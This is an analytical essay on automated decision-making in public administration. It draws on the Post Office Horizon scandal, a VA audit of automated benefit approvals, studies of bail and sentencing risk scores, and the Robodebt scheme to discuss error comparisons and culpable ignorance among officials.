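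Other subpostmasters got no correction. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000 and won in 2007, and the legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Many subpostmasters later told the public inquiry that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having problems. The Post Office's chair, Railton, has since accepted in *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

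In England and Wales the Post Office could also bring its own prosecutions, so the organisation that believed it had lost the money investigated the suspects and decided whether to charge them. One former investigator told the inquiry that his team's bonus objectives had included recovering money. Some defendants had signed accounts they knew didn't balance, and they pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison. These pleas then looked like further evidence that Horizon's figures were right.

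Roughly 1,000 people were prosecuted. Only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted, and 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Counts vary, partly because the often-quoted figure of about 700 covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions.

The cases depended heavily on who could change a branch's accounts. If only the subpostmaster and their staff could, a shortfall had to be their mistake or their theft. Fujitsu's engineers could insert transactions remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, but for years the Post Office denied that anyone outside the branch could alter its records. The accounting firm Deloitte warned the Post Office in 2014 that central staff had a way to insert such transactions, and a former Fujitsu engineer described remote access on the BBC in 2015. The Post Office admitted this only after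 subpostmasters took it to court.

More than 500 subpostmasters joined that case. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. It also confirmed that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without subpostmasters' knowledge. The judge compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office had agreed to pay £58 million shortly before the ruling, but City AM reports that most of it went on legal fees.

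In July 2025 the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the effects on people and compensation (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Williams concluded that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs, and that some Post Office staff, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data were accurate. Williams reported that 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By July 2026 the inquiry had announced no further volume, so its detailed findings on who was responsible were still to come.

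### When good faith stopped being plausible

In the early 2000s, an investigator who had been told that Horizon was reliable could have sincerely believed that a subpostmaster was stealing. It is harder to accept that people who had seen contrary evidence sincerely believed this. In autumn 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. According to a note of their meeting, one risk of telling branches was that it could help them blame Horizon for future shortfalls. Around then, the Post Office was prosecuting Seema Misra, a subpostmistress who blamed Horizon. A Post Office lawyer received an account of the bug days before her trial, but her defence did not. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. After the verdict, the same lawyer wrote that he hoped it would discourage others from attacking the system.

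The Post Office as an institution cannot plausibly be described as acting in good faith after July 2013. That month Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for it, advised in writing that its main expert witness had known of bugs and failed to tell the courts. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting but did not disclose the advice to people already convicted, who learned of it only in November 2020. It failed the condition of readiness because it withheld strong contrary evidence from those who most needed it. Some employees may have remained sincere because nobody showed them the advice.

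In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and ruled that the prosecutions had been an abuse of process. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the rest by law. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the law had cleared 611 convictions and that three compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. But 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Another 174 had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice asking about their convictions, so the process for correcting the error was missing them. A lawyer for claimants suggested that trauma and mistrust had left many of them unable to reply.

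### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how this presumption replaced a stricter rule. Section 69 of a 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

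The Law Commission sensibly wanted to remove the burden of proving in routine cases that every computer worked. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. But a Horizon bug could produce a plausible shortfall in accounts that a subpostmaster had entered correctly. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had itself argued for the change in the law.

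A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked. But a subpostmaster saw only the shortfall on the screen, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and the reports from other branches. To get that evidence, a defendant had to persuade a court to order its disclosure, which was difficult without already having some evidence of a fault.

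It's less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. It could still have mattered, since prosecutors don't need to quote a rule that nobody challenges. But the Court of Appeal mostly blamed the Post Office's conduct. It said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by insisting that Horizon was reliable and treating every shortfall as a real loss. Abolishing the presumption would not by itself have made the Post Office hand over its evidence of bugs.

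The presumption was still in force in March 2026. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it between January and April 2025 but had published no outcome by September 2026. It was considering a change that would apply only to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, and not to text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Under the amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The main practical objection to reform is that so many prosecutions use computer evidence that proving its reliability each time would clog the courts. The amendment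 largely answers this objection because most evidence of this kind goes unchallenged. Most drivers don't dispute the speed camera's clock, for example, so prosecutors would rarely have to prove its reliability.

In the debate of 10 March, peers expected the government to leave the presumption in place and change the rules of criminal procedure instead. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system. Her question is central to the Horizon cases, because a right to challenge evidence is of little use to someone who can't examine it.

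In the same debate, Lord Beamish said that Capture, an accounting program some branches used before Horizon, was also faulty. The government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

### Survivors' benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

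The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays a monthly benefit to the families of people who died because of their military service. The department automated some of these decisions to help bereaved families faster. The software reads documents such as the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, and can approve the benefit and write to the family without human involvement. It never refuses a claim, but passes any it can't approve to an employee.

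In April 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, published its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*. The review estimates that about 8,100 of the automated approvals it was examining took place between September 2023 and August 2024. At least 8,000 of them had a legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or the letter.

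An analyst had reported one of these deficiencies in April 2020. The decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out other documents the system might have used, such as proof of marriage. The team responsible closed the report the same month without taking action, because it thought that listing the certificate in the decision and the application in the letter was enough to satisfy the law. The inspectors found the same fault in their sample of decisions from 2023 and 2024, and similar errors in another 20 decisions from autumn 2025.

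The department's own quality checks were unlikely to find this error. For claims that employees handled, reviewers used a checklist covering the evidence, the reasoning and the legal requirements for the letter. For automated claims, they mainly checked whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim. The software was following its rules when it left documents off the list, so an unlawful decision could pass this check.

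The department defended having different checklists by arguing that the one for manual claims checks for differences between employees, which don't exist when software applies the same requirements every time. That is a fair reason to stop checking whether two employees would disagree, but not to skip the legal requirements, since a program that omits something from one letter will probably omit it from thousands.

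Families were also unlikely to report the problem, because they had received the benefit. The inspectors found it by examining a random sample of 160 approvals. All 160 failed the requirements for documenting evidence, and 145 of the letters left out facts the department had accepted in the family's favour. These favourable findings generally bind the department in future decisions, so they can matter years later.

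### How many of the decisions were wrong

The inspectors found that the evidence supported most of the approvals, so "8,000 of 8,100" does not mean that nearly every claim was wrongly decided. Many deficiencies concerned vague descriptions of documents, missing explanations or an internal form that listed information in the wrong order.

Only nine of the 160 sampled decisions led to an improper payment. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the inspectors arrived at central estimates of 418 such decisions in all, about 5%, and $6.7 million in improper payments. Nine cases are too few for precise estimates, so the report emphasises cautious minimums of 189 decisions, about 2%, and $2.7 million.

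A family that received an improper payment may still have been owed money. The software sometimes used the wrong start date, or failed to add money for a surviving spouse who needed a carer. *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the total includes underpayments too. Nieberg also describes a clearer mistake. The system approved $22,692 within two days after apparently confusing hypertension with pulmonary hypertension, although connecting the two would have required a medical opinion.

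The inspectors did not take a comparable sample of decisions by employees, so their report can't show whether automation made things worse. Employees also broke at least one of the same rules. The procedures manual required a long explanation of each decision, but staff told the inspectors that employees often wrote short ones. After the inspectors raised this in March 2025, the department removed the requirement for everyone. The inspectors accepted that short explanations are often appropriate, but warned that the software can't identify cases that need longer ones.

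In its formal reply in March 2026, the department agreed only in part with the recommendation to strengthen the system. It said that its automated decisions met all legal requirements and that the law set no minimum number of favourable findings. This blanket denial is less convincing because the department's own staff had agreed with the inspectors' findings on evidence and favourable findings a year earlier. The department also asked why the inspectors had treated hypertension claims as more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had sampled more of those claims to test an early suspicion, and had not concluded that they were more prone to error.

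A 2022 law also required the department to explain to Congress how it would apply certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The inspectors found that the department's plan did not disclose that software made some of these approvals alone. The department's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational and did not prohibit such approvals. Their reading of the law may be right, but it doesn't explain why the plan left out the practice.

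Good faith is still plausible here. The aim was to help families, most of whom were entitled to the money, and the team that closed the 2020 report gave a legal reason, though a weak one. The department also promised to improve the letters and revise the checklist. The VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations on the checklist and the plan for Congress in July 2026. In late August, its recommendation to strengthen the automated system was still open, and the department had set itself a deadline of 31 October.

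## Are the human decisions that these systems replace any better?

The inspectors did not measure how often employees make the same mistakes as the veterans' benefits software, so it is unclear whether the software's 5% rate of improper payments is a bad result. Defenders of automation often complain that such comparisons are missing, and they have good evidence that human decisions are worse than they look.

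### Inconsistent, slow and hard to correct

Two officials with the same file often reach different decisions, and one official may decide differently on Monday and on Friday. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction. Both add to the total error:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

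Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments.

A formula can have a much smaller squared error than officials and still leave people further short of the care they need, on average. Suppose some people each need 20 hours of home care a week. Officials award them 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so the average squared error is 36. A formula gives them all 17 hours, so its bias is 3, its noise is 0 and its squared error is 9. Squared error treats too much care and too little as equally bad, but too little usually does more harm. If the officials' awards follow a bell curve, people fall short by an average of about 2.4 hours, counting those who get enough as zero. With the formula, everyone falls short by 3 hours.

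Judges are among the best-studied human decision-makers. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on them and on the risk scores that some courts use. Asylum judges differ enormously in how they decide, even when courts assign cases at random. Judges also tend to use less information than they claim. In one experiment on bail, a two-factor rule best explained three-quarters of the participants' decisions. American courts that claim to weigh up to 13 factors in trademark disputes appear to rely on two.

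Some of the variation between judges reflects different values rather than mistakes. A stricter judge prevents more crimes but also jails more people who would have done no harm. Even when judges differ only in their values, an asylum seeker's future can depend on which judge the court happens to assign.

Human decisions are also slow, and waiting does harm. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply for a benefit. Officials take six weeks and wrongly refuse 5% of them, while a program decides at once and wrongly refuses 7%. Everyone who is wrongly refused wins an appeal 20 weeks later. Applicants spend a total of 70,000 weeks without the benefit if officials decide, 60,000 of them waiting for the first decision, compared with 14,000 if the program decides. The less accurate program is far better for applicants as a whole, although this would be less clear if many of the 200 extra people it wrongly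 refused never appealed.

Finally, an institution can inspect a written rule and change it everywhere at once. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the hospital-cost study and an earlier study of hiring, made this argument in a 2019 *New York Times* article. He and a colleague had to send out thousands of invented résumés to show that employers discriminated, and their findings offered no simple way to change the employers' behaviour. In the hospital study, researchers could find the algorithm's bias in its records and remove most of that bias by changing what the algorithm predicted.

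That advantage depends on people having access to the system and being willing to act on its errors. The company that sells COMPAS, the reoffending score, publishes little about how it works, so outside researchers have had to reconstruct it. The Post Office had years of warnings about Horizon's errors but continued to defend the system.

### The New York bail simulation

A formula's consistency is worth little if its predictions are bad. Dressel and Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But unlike judges, the participants were told after each answer whether they were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in similar experiments without this feedback.

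*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) instead studied real decisions, in bail cases that New York City judges heard between 2008 and 2013. In each case a judge had to predict what the defendant would do if released before trial. The researchers trained an algorithm on information that the judges also had at the hearing. It built a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before.

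They then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided whom to jail. It could have either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, although the researchers found reductions in every category, including violent crime. In the simulation, the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

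The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offences and treated low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

A second model, trained to imitate the judges, did better than the judges themselves. A model that copies judges' habits will also copy their biases, so a likely reason for the improvement is that it left out their noise.

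### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Simulations like this one face the selective-labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, so judges' decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data that the old one produced.

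Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. A judge jails 40 who seem worrying in person and releases 60, of whom 12, or 20%, miss court. An analyst who assumes the other 40 would have behaved the same way predicts 20 missed hearings if all 100 go free. But if the judge was right to worry and half of those 40 would have missed court, the true number is 32. The analyst's estimate makes an algorithm that would release all 100 look better than it is, because it ignores what only the judge could see.

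Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. An invented example shows why this helps:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss court.
2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 and picks the riskiest 100 to jail. Court records show that 60 of these 100 missed court.
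3. That leaves 800 people released, of whom 120 missed court. At the same release rate, the algorithm would have had 30 fewer missed hearings than the strict judge.

The outcomes for all 900 are known because the lenient judge released them. But this method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did. The headline figures also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, including some whom even the most lenient judges would not release. For them, the researchers had to try different assumptions about what the judges had seen, so the words "up to" matter in both figures.

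Another problem is that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. Bail was a good choice of decision to study because the law told the New York judges to consider little besides the defendant's risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about the judges' aims. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on how one weighed crime against jailing.

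### What judges did with the scores

The simulation replaced the judges, but real courts usually give judges a score and let them decide. The results there have been much less impressive.

Virginia began using risk scores for some sentencing decisions in the early 2000s, aiming to send fewer low-risk nonviolent offenders to prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares nonviolent offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid prison. The two groups were nearly identical, so differences in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

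The scores influenced judges, though fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison received one. But the overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because higher-risk people went to prison more often. If the scores had helped judges choose the right people to imprison, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

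Age is part of the explanation, because young people reoffend more and so get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Some decisions that look like bad predictions may therefore be acts of leniency, and this could also be true of bail decisions. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

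The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random share of bail hearings, the judge received a recommendation along with the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. The judge then released the defendant on a promise to return or required cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

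Randomisation offers a neat way around the selective-labels problem. A judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misses court, and requiring bail from someone who would have returned anyway. The second kind is invisible. But let *c* be the number of people in a group who would return if released. Among those the judge releases, let *M* be the number who miss court and *A* the number who attend. Then

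errors = *M* + (*c* − *A*)

Suppose two randomly chosen groups have 1,000 hearings each, and let *c* be the number of people in a group who would attend court if released. An error is releasing someone who misses court or detaining someone who would have attended. Without scores, judges release 750 people, of whom 150 miss court and 600 attend, so they make 150 + (*c* − 600) = *c* − 450 errors. With scores, they release 720, of whom 140 miss court and 580 attend, so they make 140 + (*c* − 580) = *c* − 440 errors. Nobody knows *c*, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were chosen at random, so it cancels out. In this example, the scores cause ten extra errors.

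In the real trial, the scores did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Judges went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases when they couldn't see it and about 25% when they could. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly because they would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

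An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect, although the scores may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. Danser, Greiner and colleagues' summary of the final report, *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, describes modest changes in decisions but none in crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

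### Why the simulation and the trials disagree

The New York and Wisconsin results don't contradict each other, because the studies tested different tools in different courts. The New York algorithm searched a large dataset for complicated patterns, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which pretrial tools like this assessment scored 0.64 to 0.73 at ranking defendants by risk, where 0.5 is chance, so these tools are useful but far from impressive.

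The Wisconsin tool also had a low threshold for recommending cash bail. In the hearings without scores, it would have recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while judges required it from 25%. A tool can rank people reasonably well and still make many errors because officials set its threshold too low. With a higher threshold, the Wisconsin tool's recommendations might have compared better with the judges' decisions.

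Judges can also improve on an algorithm if they have information it lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study in which Angelova and colleagues compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm. Some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances that weren't available to it. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having out-of-state addresses, which was a poor predictor of risk. Requiring all judges to follow the algorithm would therefore prevent some mistakes but also overrule the judges who do better than it.

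A recommendation may also change what judges are willing to risk, even if it tells them nothing new. Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that they protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. Stevenson and Doleac offer a similar explanation for why sex offenders' sentences fell in Virginia, even though the scores there could only authorise longer ones.

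Across the wider literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. One pooled analysis of 22 studies is more favourable, with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which would lower a 50% chance of jail to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Dane County's randomised trial found no such reduction.

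Outside the courts, too, there is little evidence that automated decision systems improve social outcomes; Raji and colleagues describe it as slim or inconsistent at best. The New York evidence therefore gives good reason to think that a well-built algorithm could make better bail decisions than many judges, but much less reason to expect better decisions from an agency that buys a ready-made score and hands it to its staff.

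### Fewer errors, but all in one place

A system that makes fewer mistakes overall may not be an improvement for everyone. Suppose officials decide 100,000 cases and get 8% wrong, with the errors spread evenly. A new system gets only 4% wrong, but all of its errors fall within one group of 10,000 people, such as those paid every four weeks. The error rate for that group rises from 8% to 40%.

| | Officials | System | System, with officials deciding the group's cases |
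| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the group of 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 4,000 (40%) | 800 (8%) |
| Errors among the other 90,000 | 7,200 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| All errors | 8,000 (8%) | 4,000 (4%) | 800 (0.8%) |

If every error does the same harm, the system halves the total harm. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to would have good reason to prefer it, because their risk would fall from 8% to 4%. But for people in the group of 10,000, the risk would rise from 8% to 40% so that everyone else's could fall to zero, and someone who cares mainly about fairness could reasonably prefer to keep the officials.

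Concentrating errors on the same people can also increase the total harm. Suppose the decisions recur every month, each error costs a claimant $400, and anyone who misses three payments in a row also loses their flat, which costs them another $5,000. If officials' errors are independent from month to month, a claimant's chance of three in a row is 0.08³, so about 51 people lose their flats. If the system fails the same people every month, 4,000 people lose theirs. Over three months, the system makes half as many errors as the officials but causes $24.8 million of harm, compared with about $9.9 million from the officials.

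The last column of the table shows a better option than either. Once the agency knows where the system fails, it can send those 10,000 cases to officials and cut the total to 800 errors. This is an advantage of concentrated errors, since nobody could do the same with mistakes scattered among hundreds of officials. But someone has to measure error rates by group first, and the agency can't tell from an average of 4% that this is necessary.

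The choice of measure can also hide unfairness. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) studies systems that rank people for scarce help, such as housing. It shows that when the highest-ranked people are served first, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as help becomes scarcer.

A hypothetical city has two groups of 1,000 homeless people. Its top priority category for housing contains 600 people from the first group and 200 from the second. With 800 places, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second get housing. If the city cuts this to 80 places and houses one in ten of the top category from each group, the figures fall to 6% and 2%. The gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 4, so the service might look fairer, but people in the first group are still three times as likely to get a home.

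### What a fair comparison needs

Raji and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure how a system changes decisions and outcomes, not only how accurately it predicts. For a comparison between a system and the officials it would replace, that means checking at least five things:

- **The same cases.** Employees who handle the veterans' claims that the software can't approve get the harder ones, so they could have a higher error rate even if they were better at the job.
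- **Both kinds of error.** If 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will is right 95% of the time and useless. An agency also has to decide how many false positives it would accept to avoid one false negative.
- **The distribution of harm.** This includes error rates for each group and how often the same person is wronged repeatedly.
- **The time to correction.** Fixing a program is usually quicker than retraining hundreds of officials, but the comparison should also count the time it takes to find the mistake.
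- **Any change in volume.** A system that halves the error rate reduces the number of errors only if the agency makes fewer than twice as many decisions as before.

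## When does good faith stop being an excuse?

Even a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced will wrong some people, and they will want to know who is to blame. The people responsible often say they didn't know. That may be true, but it may not excuse them, because a person can be to blame for not knowing.

### Blame for ignorance

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read a recent article in his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it the "benighting act", which kept him ignorant of the danger. The treatment is the "unwitting wrongful act" that follows from it.

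Is the doctor to blame for the treatment, or only for not reading the journal? Suppose a colleague also ignored the journal but never had such a patient. If they are to blame only for not reading it, the two doctors are equally to blame, although only one harmed a baby. The same question arises when two agencies skip the same test but only one has a faulty program.

Gideon Rosen drew a more radical conclusion in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). His argument runs roughly like this:

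1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier blameworthy act or omission, such as not asking a question they had a duty to ask.
3. They committed that earlier failure either knowingly or out of ignorance. If it was out of ignorance, the argument returns to step 1.
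4. The chain can therefore end only at a moment when the person knew that they were acting wrongly, all things considered, and did it anyway.
5. Outsiders can almost never tell whether there was such a moment. A manager who skipped a test may have known better, or may have persuaded herself that the test was unnecessary.

Rosen does not conclude that nobody is ever to blame. He concludes that we can rarely be confident that a particular person is.

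William FitzPatrick rejected the fourth step in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008). He argued that people are to blame for ignorance that results from vices such as overconfidence, laziness or a habit of dismissing critics, if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it given their abilities and opportunities. This applies even if they never noticed they were doing wrong. Neil Levy replied in 2009 that people who can't see these habits as faults have no reason, from their own point of view, to change them, so it may be unfair to expect them to.

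Levy's reply is somewhat convincing about private individuals but much less so about officials. A department's rules require its managers to get legal advice and answer complaints, so a manager has a reason to do these things even if she sees nothing wrong with her habits.

### The same belief at four moments

How much we can expect someone to investigate depends on the warnings they have already received. The payday program makes 1,000 wrong decisions a week, each costing a claimant $400, for a weekly total of $400,000. Suppose a reasonable manager would initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 5%, and each warning she receives is ten times as likely if the program is flawed as if it is sound. One warning raises the chance of a flaw to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 84%.

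| Moment | Chance of a serious flaw | Expected harm from another week without checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 5% | None yet, because the program isn't running |
| Launch | 5% | $20,000 |
| First warning | 34% | $138,000 |
| Repeated warning | 84% | $336,000 |

The manager may sincerely believe at all four moments that the program works. At the design stage, she has a fair excuse for not knowing about four-weekly pay, but a weaker one for not asking anyone who runs a payroll. By the launch, people depend on her being right. After the first warning, she needs a reason to dismiss it. After several, she can stay sincere only by explaining each one away, which is the sort of habit FitzPatrick had in mind.

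In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If checking the program against real payrolls costs $1,000, the manager fails this test from the first week.

The odds rise this quickly only if the warnings are independent. Ten newspaper articles about one claimant are closer to one warning than to ten. Reassurance from a trustworthy source should lower the odds, which mattered in Robodebt.

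### What Robodebt officials heard

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran the payments and proposed the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for benefit policy and law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation report shows what they knew and when.

When the scheme was being designed, Social Services already had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation, and he agreed that they should develop it. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March did not mention averaging, and officials had marked on its checklist that no legislation was needed. The investigators found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled two Social Services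 officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging.

Officials who believed what Withnell told them had a reasonable, though imperfect, excuse at the launch. The investigators criticised Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, for failing to check afterwards that Human Services had done what it promised.

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly suggesting that averaging was unlawful. In January 2017, lawyers at Human Services drafted advice on this, but before passing it on they removed a recommendation to consult external lawyers. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, wrote on 21 January that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by asking outsiders. Two days later the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, recommended a full external review if the department wanted assurance, and Golightly in effect turned it down.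 Golightly died in 2021, so neither inquiry could hear her side.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was also examining the scheme. In April 2017 he concluded that it complied with the law, but Wilson had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. Officials elsewhere who read the conclusion then had more reason to trust the scheme, so Wilson's deception made their false beliefs about it more excusable.

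The warnings continued in 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled repeatedly that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's upper level, from which the question could have gone to the Federal Court. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not lawful, but the department never had it finalised. The government ended the practice only after the Solicitor-General's advice of September 2019.

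Renée Leon, who then ran Human Services, told the Royal Commission that her minister, Stuart Robert, dismissed that advice. Robert denied this, according to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023). He said he had defended the scheme in public despite his own doubts because he might have been wrong and because he had to support cabinet policy until formal advice arrived. Those reasons could justify keeping his doubts to himself, but they are poor reasons for giving the public assurances he did not believe.

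### The findings and the replies

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. The chapter's substance became public only in March 2026.

| Person | What the Royal Commission alleged | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Knew the cabinet proposal hid averaging and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
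| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services until 2017 | Misled cabinet, stopped a request for legal advice and suppressed a consultant's report | No corrupt conduct |
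| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

These results came slowly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first decided in 2024 not to act. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy took over the case.

Campbell replied that she had not noticed what was missing from the proposal. Her department had about 34,000 people and was involved in 58 proposals in that budget. She said she was concentrating on their costs because the law was Social Services' job. The investigators thought this could well be true, partly because the head of Social Services had missed the problem too. They also found that lawyers kept working on the requested legal advice for three days after Campbell returned from leave, and that no witness or document showed an order to stop.

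The investigators also argued that Campbell had no believable motive, since a successful official would hardly risk her career on a deception that would soon come out. This is their weakest argument, because Robodebt lasted more than four years and survived an Ombudsman's investigation. Independent Australia points out that Morrison became Treasurer in 2015 and Campbell became head of the foreign affairs department in 2021. These promotions don't prove that either of them deceived anyone, but they make ambition a more plausible motive than the investigators supposed.

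Morrison's case depends on how much a minister must ask. In February he had agreed to a brief that said the law would have to change, but the proposal he took to cabinet in March said it would not. The investigators accepted that committee members worked from short summaries and seldom looked at the full proposals attached. They reasoned that if he had asked about the difference, officials would probably have reassured him. That suggests asking might not have stopped the scheme, but it doesn't show that he took enough care, just as Smith's doctor would still have been careless if his journal had been lost in the post.

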